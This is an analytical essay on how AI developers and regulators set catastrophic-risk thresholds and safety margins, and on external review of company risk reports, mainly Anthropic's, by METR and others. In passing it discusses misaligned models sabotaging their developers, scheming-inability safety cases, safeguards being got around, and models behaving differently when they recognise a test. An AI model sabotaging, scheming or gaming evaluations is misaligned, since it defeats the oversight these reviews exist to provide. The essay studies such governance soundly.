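At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Most of the thresholds developers have published since then are capability thresholds, which set a level of AI ability, rather than a level of risk, at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards.

A limit on the risk itself might be that a model should add no more than a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic biological attack. To check whether a model met that limit, someone would have to estimate

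*added risk per year* ≈ *N* × *s* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

Here *N* is the number of groups that would try to use the model for such an attack each year, and *s* is the share that would get past its safeguards. A group would succeed with probability *q*₁ if it got past the safeguards and *q*₀ if it had no help from the model.

Suppose 40 groups try, 5% get past the safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. The added risk is 40 × 0.05 × 0.005, or one in 100 per year, which is ten times the limit. Safeguards that let through only 0.5% of the groups would cut the added risk to one in 1,000.

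These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Testers can learn something about *q*₁ by checking how much a model helps people with laboratory problems, and about *s* by trying to break its safeguards. Nobody has good data on *N*, because would-be attackers hide their intentions. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to choose a level of risk first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

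A company that skips the first step still chooses how much risk to accept, but nobody else can see what it chose. The risk at a given level of ability can also change. If ten times as many groups gain access to the same model, *N* rises tenfold even though the test scores stay the same.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has four capability thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. The policy is the most detailed public example of a company's rules on outside review.

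| Threshold | What the AI could do | Terms that need a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use one | "Significantly help", "serious potential" |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred worldwide | "Functionally substitute" |
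| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe | "Plausible", "substantially higher" |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | "Plausible", "substantially attributable" |

Some of this is fairly precise. Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one, so if the resources and efficiency behind AI models normally grow ninefold in a year, the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. But the table contains no probability of catastrophe. Above the first threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. "Significantly" is as vague here as "appreciable" is in the definition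 of an acceptable daily intake.

### The European code

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", or risks to society at large. They can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that drafted its safety and security chapter, and Anderljung was a vice-chair.

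The Code leaves the thresholds to the developer and doesn't specify a maximum risk. For each systemic risk, the developer defines "tiers" based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has yet reached. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if it decides the risk is acceptable.

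It does require a safety margin, under Measure 4.1. The margin must be "appropriate" and take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change. For example, the model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong. Testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, a problem known as under-elicitation, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
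- The safeguards may fail because someone gets around them, switches them off or subverts them.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at solving 60% of a set of laboratory-planning problems, and its new model solves 40%. In the past, outside testers have gotten scores up to 10 points higher than the company's own, and updates after release have added up to 8. Adding both gives 58%, just under the threshold. Reviewers could check the 10 and the 8 against past results and ask whether they overlap, since an update might make a model easier to test well without making it more capable. They could not determine from this evidence whether 60% was the right threshold.

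Safeguards matter more once a model has passed the tier and the developer is relying on them. In the earlier calculation, if attackers found a trick that raised the share getting past the safeguards from 5% to 10%, the added risk would double to one in 50. A developer with a margin for this would need a case that still holds at 10%.

These are all uncertainty allowances, so the Code is clearer about what a margin should cover than about what it should achieve. In fisheries terms, the developer sets both *P*\* and σ. The Code's drafters did suggest one separation of roles inside the company. A developer can meet part of its duties by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products, though that executive still works for the company.

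The developer must justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. A reviewer can later check whether any of those conditions have occurred. If a developer says its justification depends on nobody raising the score above 60%, a published score of 65% would oblige it to update the justification.

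The AI Office gets this justification by the time the model goes on sale. The Office may let a developer acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim version gives the reasons for proceeding. The test results and any outside evaluators' reports could therefore arrive three weeks after the conclusion they are meant to support. The Code does not require the developer to wait for the Office's approval. Under the Act, the Commission can arrange its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Officials can therefore reject a developer's view of acceptable risk, but usually only after people have begun to use the model.

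Outside evaluators have a narrower job. Unless a model is similar to one already judged safe, the developer must have qualified independent evaluators test it. The developer must give them enough time (the Code's benchmark is 20 business days for most tests), computing power and engineering help and, where appropriate, a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. It must also attach any available reports from the evaluators and explain whether and how their input affected its decision. The Code does not require them to judge whether the tiers are in the right place or the margin is wide enough, so they review only the evidence.

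If a developer searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, it may proceed, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much wider the safety margin should then be, and the developer decides that too.

After release, the developer must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These evaluators can publicly argue that a tier is too high, but the Code does not require the developer to respond.

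### Anthropic's review terms

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, giving its arguments about how much risk its models pose and its reasons for going ahead. Its own experts write the report, and their colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and decide on any plans that depend on it.

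An external reviewer receives the report with few or no redactions and publishes comments on four subjects:

1. Whether it contains enough information to assess the risks.
2. How strong its reasoning and analysis are.
3. Which of its key claims the reviewer disagrees with, and why.
4. How Anthropic could reduce the risks further.

The first two make up an evidence review. The third can go much further, because a risk report must explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks, and that is presumably a key claim. A reviewer who disputed it would be judging the level of protection. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic therefore permits a threshold review without asking for one, and has not told reviewers what level of risk to assume if they want to review only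 the evidence. These terms would also let a reviewer report a flaw in the analysis together with a personal view about acceptable risk, as the ozone panel did.

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits too much for outsiders to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the public version omits too much. The Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors, can also ask for a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers, so the executives cannot pick a friendly reviewer on their own.

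Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, normally after executives have approved it. Reviewers then have 30 days, so their criticism can arrive after the decision, which the Red Book committee had wanted to avoid. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

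About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic kept its main procedural promises. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the third party could find that the right people had signed a risk report on time even if the report was wrong.

Neither kind of reviewer has a formal role in changing the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic revised the threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July. Under the July wording, AI could speed up research greatly without crossing the threshold if something else slowed research enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic's reason is that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. The argument is reasonable,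 but testing it is not part of a compliance reviewer's job.

Whether a model has crossed the threshold can also depend on how Anthropic treats uncertainty. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley research group that tests AI models, published a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

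The policy refers to a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect", but does not specify how confident Anthropic must be. If it had to act as soon as it could no longer rule out a doubling, a range reaching 3 would be more than enough. If a doubling had to be more likely than not, the estimate would be close to the threshold. If Anthropic had to be confident that the pace had at least doubled, a range starting at 1.3 would not be enough. More data would narrow the range, but choosing among these rules means deciding how cautious to be.

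Anthropic seems to have reached the same conclusion as Cotra. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, reports secondhand that the wording of the company's stock-market filing changed from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it by 10 November. If so, the first condition for mandatory external review now holds.

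### The margin that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once had a numerical safety margin. Under the first version of its policy, in 2023, it aimed to detect dangerous abilities while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach them. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of training. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase, so a model that barely passed one test would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the danger level at the next.

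In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a rule calling for informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's abilities. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions.

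Toxicologists had a similar problem with their factor of 100 and kept it. Even a default that nobody can fully justify gives reviewers something to check and makes it obvious when a company uses a smaller one. The argument for dropping Anthropic's sixfold buffer is that it might have given false comfort, since abilities may sometimes appear suddenly. Anthropic could have kept six as a minimum and used a larger margin when the evidence was poor. With only an informal estimate, reviewers have to reconstruct the margin before they can judge its size.

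The judgment has become harder since then. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, its promise to delay has depended on its competitors. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay a model that passes the research threshold until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. A rival's actions can therefore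 change the level of protection even if Anthropic's model stays the same. When Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others would create the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the risk report.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two main thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify an acceptable probability of such harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees them. OpenAI may use outside testers and seek expert opinions, but under this framework these outsiders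 have no veto.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets lower "alert" levels on its tests, which are meant to give warning before a model could reach a critical level between rounds of testing. This resembles Anthropic's old buffer, although Google DeepMind chooses how much warning it needs. When a model reaches a critical level, staff write a case that its risks are acceptably low, and an internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate.

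The three companies give outsiders somewhat different roles, and Anthropic's promise to publish a reviewer's disagreements goes further than the other two companies' 2025 frameworks. At all three, executives decide how much risk is acceptable, and a board can usually intervene. The public, who would bear most of the harm, have no part in the decision.

### Laws, pledges and embedded evaluators

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, turned some of these voluntary policies into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them if they don't follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it lets each developer decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable. California may therefore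 end up enforcing a lax threshold. Developers must describe how they use third parties, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

Two other Californian bills, as introduced in 2025, dealt with the reviewers themselves. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and given people a way to report their misconduct. It addressed whether auditors could be trusted, regardless of what clients asked them to assess. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. The licensed organisations would have applied their own standards, which is closer to NASA's technical authority than to a review panel. The attorney general would have had to watch their incentives, because if developers could choose among several certifiers and paid the one they chose,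 each certifier would have a reason to set slightly easier standards than its rivals.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* calls it a commitment by the companies to police themselves. An auditor of internal controls normally checks whether they work as the company describes. Such an auditor could confirm that the right committee had approved every release without assessing whether that committee tolerates too much risk.

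Embedded evaluators would see more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would do the same. Independent experts would get the same access as employees and check how well the company follows its safety rules, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). They might catch a waiver that nobody wrote down, or a test that staff quietly repeated until the model passed. But they would still be checking compliance, and an evaluator who thinks a rule is too weak needs somewhere to report it. The companies could easily fix this by letting evaluators publish a list of rules they consider inadequate, separately from the breaches they find.

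Reviewers' independence also depends partly on who pays them. Anthropic bars organisations with a financial interest in it from acting as reviewers, and says that reviewers' income and reputation should not depend entirely on working for Anthropic and similar companies. This allows paid reviewers who have other clients. The European code requires developers to supply the computing power and support that evaluators need, so developers pay part of the cost of their own evaluation.

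According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research. For the November study, Anthropic supplied about 11 weeks of internal data and let METR interview employees. A group that depends on such access could lose it after a harsh report. METR has been critical anyway, finding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Still, reviewers would be safer if the law guaranteed their access.

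### Moving the decision away from developers

Koessler and her co-authors thought regulators should ultimately define how much AI risk is acceptable. In 2025, Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to give regulators a starting point. Their paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed thresholds for risks in eight categories, from biological weapons to discrimination. It advised aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data are scarce and AI changes quickly. The advantage is that a regulator would have a draft to amend before any company had a stake in a particular number.

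Surveys of experts give less guidance on who should decide. In 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 specialists about 27 ways of reducing risks from general-purpose AI. The three that stood out were incident reporting, pre-release risk assessments and third-party pre-release audits. The support for audits is good evidence that specialists want outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show that they want the auditors to choose the level of protection.

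Anthropic's policy also recommends that third parties govern all the relevant developers, determine which of them must make a case for safety, and "determine which such arguments are adequate". It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this voluntarily in the short run. It favors national rules that are similar enough that countries don't compete by lowering their standards.

Amodei made the proposal more specific in an essay on 30 November 2026, calling for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license" (quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). UA.News reports that developers would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it, and that a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. On the same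 day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become.

Amodei's scheme would move the final decision to a public body, at least for releases, but the scheme would still need a definition of "too dangerous". If legislators leave that to the regulator, and the regulator leaves it to the licensed testers, a private testing laboratory could choose the level of protection without anyone having asked it to. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the regulator to publish a goal for each type of catastrophe and the testers to report how confident they are that a model meets it.

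For now, AI companies set their own safety thresholds, and Anthropic has been fairly open that competition is one reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If that is right, a company is justified in refusing to bind itself alone. The same reasoning is a strong argument for a common threshold set by someone else, because a rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage. Anthropic also draws this conclusion. Until such a rule exists, every developer can cite its competitors as a reason not to wait, and the public has no way to check how much each would have lost by waiting.

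Another reason is that the science changes too fast for fixed rules, though this applies to tests rather than goals. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed so often that having even its own board approve them beforehand was impractical. A legislature would be slower still. But a goal such as "no more than a one-in-1,000 chance a year" need not change when a better test comes along, so legislators could fix the goal and let the companies and their reviewers keep updating the tests.

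Anthropic also points out that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing risk reports, and describes its own external reviews as an experiment. This makes it hard to hand the analysis to outside reviewers, but it is a weaker reason to let companies choose the level of protection.

The remaining reason is secrecy. Anthropic redacted a good deal of METR's November study, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right about the details, but a regulator could read them in confidence,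 as the AI Office can under the European code. People can also say how large a risk they would accept without knowing how a company trains its models.

Developers can also be stricter than their thresholds require. On the day of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying the early training of its next one by at least six weeks. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Anthropic's executives will judge that progress themselves. They could also have decided not to wait, and outsiders would have had no agreed standard for calling either decision wrong.

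## What AI reviewers have judged and whether they should judge margins

Without an agreed standard, outside reviewers have so far avoided judging how much risk is acceptable. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, and a separate group of six people reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument about one of its Gemini models. In each case the reviewers mainly checked whether the company's evidence supported its claims. They found some serious faults, but the companies could still choose their own thresholds and reword them later.

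### METR's first two reviews

In its first risk report, written in the summer of 2025, Anthropic estimated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning the chance that the model would act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) explained that its policy did not yet rely on such a report, because Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant capability threshold, and described METR's review as a pilot.

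According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff read the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and some of the underlying test data. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions behind the report's argument, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. They then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

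The checklist was useful anyway. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which reviewers treat as evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found signs that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR rated 16 claims, agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic corrected many of them, and the final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. All the issues concerned missing information or weak reasoning. METR made only one explicit value judgment, at Anthropic's request. It thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency.

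Anthropic did not ask METR whether a very low risk of catastrophe was low enough, and had not specified how low "very low" was. When it announced the report in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company said it was not arguing that it had achieved a risk level chosen in advance. In its review, METR rates the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" further on, which Anthropic treats as different ratings. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It made the change to reflect uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Without numbers, outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic raised its estimate to allow for that uncertainty.

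In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It mainly doubted that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough, because the model might behave differently when it recognises a test and the tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour. METR added that it was more confident because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

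### The survey of sixteen employees

In May METR published a harsher review, of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research and is not very close to doing so.
2. AI research is a good early indicator for other dangerous fields of research.
3. **Thus:** the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field is very low.

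Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of this ability, so those tests were no longer informative. For the first step, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 49%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would have chosen this answer unanimously, and Anthropic would have learned almost nothing about whether the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

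Five of the 16 participants had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, so the correct count was 15 out of 16, and METR treated the miscount as a significant issue. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. The larger problem is that Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. If it had also questioned the other 11, some might have raised their answers.

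METR also objected to the survey's wording. The title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's earlier experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

METR rated the reasoning behind each claim separately from whether it agreed with the claim. These are its ratings for the main argument:

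| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields, and is not very close | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from the model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

METR could accept the first and last rows while doubting the step between them because it based the conclusion on other evidence. It used its own tests and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had been limited to the evidence in Anthropic's report.

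Months of public use are much better evidence than one safe spaceflight, because many people tried the model on many tasks. But Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released Opus 4.6 in February. A reviewer who had read the same file on the day of release would probably have told the company that it had not made its case. There will be no such evidence for models that stay inside the company. Anthropic's August report covers one such model, called Model 2, which the company considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model until then. Reviewers of Model 2 have only the company's evidence and any tests they can run themselves.

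METR's doubt about the middle row comes close to a margin review. Anthropic had estimated how far its model was from *full* automation. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously before then, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. If so, the danger starts before full automation, and the margin is narrower than the distance Anthropic estimated. METR's November study of later models examined this kind of speed-up.

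The review of this one section took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April, while Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment on an entire risk report in 30 days. METR published two versions, one on the report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the first, which lets readers see what the review changed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and METR hopes to remove such vetoes in future. But METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

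### Google DeepMind's undefined harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed it, each working about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with the company, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end.

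The reviewers' first problem was that Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm". Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. The reviewers answered that society had reached no consensus, and that nobody can review a safety claim until someone defines the harm. They defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

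The reviewers' definition of severe harm affected what they could conclude. Google DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that an AI under similar oversight would therefore need exceptional skill at concealment to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure was severe by the reviewers' definition, but a cut-off of $100 million would have included both. Both were accidents, so they are better evidence that one unchecked change can do great damage than that a model could do so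 deliberately.

Barrett and colleagues also made judgments that don't depend on how "severe" is defined. They judged that Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. Someone who counted only a trillion-dollar loss as severe could accept both judgments.

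The reviewers also had to decide how demanding to be. They used the car industry's method of rating hazards and concluded that the possible harm was severe, exposure could be high if staff used the model across Google, and it was unclear whether people could keep control. They therefore held the safety case to a high standard, which it did not meet. But they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the document to make a release decision or had published it only as research, and the standard would have been too strict for a research paper. They acknowledged that the gaps were common to the whole field. They ended up setting part of the required level of protection themselves, but wrote that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing.

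METR has since tried assessing companies directly instead of reviewing their arguments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it published. With this approach, reviewers aren't limited to the claims a company chooses to make, but the company can still keep an awkward fact out of the public version.

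### A threshold reworded before the verdict

Anthropic's August 2026 report raises a question that none of these reviews addressed, which is whether its models would have crossed an earlier version of the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons. Until May, that threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" sounds very much like "significantly help", so the models might well have crossed the old one.

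Anthropic said the change was meant to more closely track the danger it cares about. That is plausible, because a model could save a weapons team a lot of time without relieving the shortage of specialists that holds the team back. Reviewers could check whether that shortage is the main obstacle, but they could not determine from the evidence how much help, short of replacing a specialist, should trigger stronger safeguards.

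Anthropic's policy doesn't require outside review of a change of wording, and neither The Next Web's account nor the other commentary on the August report mentions any such review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of that report but had not. On 2 April, Anthropic also reworded its threshold for automated research while METR was still reviewing the section on that subject, and METR's review does not discuss the change. Anthropic reworded the threshold again in July and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

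The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher when a model is about to trigger the rule, because people are most likely to rationalise then. As an easy safeguard, reviewers could apply the old and new wordings to the same models and publish both results. This would not require them to judge how much risk is acceptable.

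Anthropic published one review with the August report, written by its own model Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. The review criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, especially when the report is partly about that model, but in 24 minutes it searched more internal records than an outside team could read in a month.

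### Sixty failed trials

A hypothetical example shows what a reviewer could challenge under each remit. A developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold of 10% success on a dangerous laboratory-planning task. Its new model fails all 60 attempts.

Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The developer finds the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is the 95% upper bound:

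*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The developer then allows for the possibility that its own testing was too weak, because outside testers have sometimes achieved twice its success rates. It could also allow for later improvement, since updates after release have raised success rates by up to half.

| Allowances included | Upper bound on the success rate | Result against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | Pass |
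| Weak testing (× 2) | 9.7% | Pass |
| Weak testing and later improvement (× 2 × 1.5) | 14.6% | Fail |

The developer stops at the second row and announces that the model has passed.

Evidence reviewers could overturn this without mentioning the missing 1.5. If they reread the transcripts and found that one of the 60 failures was really a success, the upper bound would rise to 7.7%, and doubling it would give 15.3%. They might instead learn that the developer had tried 20 problems three times each. If attempts at the same problem nearly always end the same way, the developer has in effect run only 20 trials, and the upper bound is 13.9% before any allowance.

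A developer can pass an evidence review by claiming less. If the developer claimed that the model will stay below 10% until the next risk report, the reviewers could object to the missing 1.5, because the evidence doesn't support that claim. If it claimed only that the model is below 10% today, they would have to agree, because later improvement is irrelevant.

Margin reviewers could object in either case, provided the developer's goal covers the whole time that people will be using the model. They would also check whether the allowances overlap. Suppose the outside testers had doubled the success rate with better instructions, and most of the later improvement came from the same instructions. Multiplying by both 2 and 1.5 would then count one cause twice, and the model might deserve to pass. If the two were separate, the reviewers could tell the developer that 29 more trials would settle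 the matter, as long as the model failed them all. That would make 89 failures in a row, which would lower the bound to 3.3%, and three times that is 9.9%.

Margin reviewers could test the 10% threshold too if the developer had stated a goal, such as adding no more than a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe a year. In the previous section's example, 40 groups tried to misuse a model each year and 5% of them, or two groups, got past its safeguards. Suppose that nobody can do the task without the model and that one completed task in 200 leads to a catastrophe. At a 10% success rate, the added risk is 2 × 0.10 × 0.005, or one in 1,000 a year, which meets the goal. If one completed task in 50 led to a catastrophe, the risk would be four times the goal and the threshold would have to fall to 2.5%.

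Only reviewers who judge thresholds could object to the one in 1,000 or to the 95% confidence level. The choice of confidence level affects whether the model passes. At 80% it passes with both allowances included, at 7.9%, but at 99% it fails with the doubling alone, at 14.8%.

| Number | Evidence review | Margin review | Threshold review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 failures in 60 trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
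| Upper bound of 4.9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factor of 2 | Whether past tests support it | Also whether it fits the goal | Yes |
| Missing factor of 1.5 | Only if the developer's claim covers the future | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold of 10% | No | Only against a stated goal | Yes |
| 95% confidence | No | No | Yes |
| Goal of one in 1,000 a year | No | No | Yes |

### Keeping reviewers to the evidence

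The case for the narrowest remit is partly about blame. Anthropic's executives decide whether to release a model, and their board can dismiss them, injured people can sue them and legislators can question them. METR's staff don't answer to the public in any of these ways. If they also decided how much risk was acceptable, the executives could defend a bad release by saying METR had approved it.

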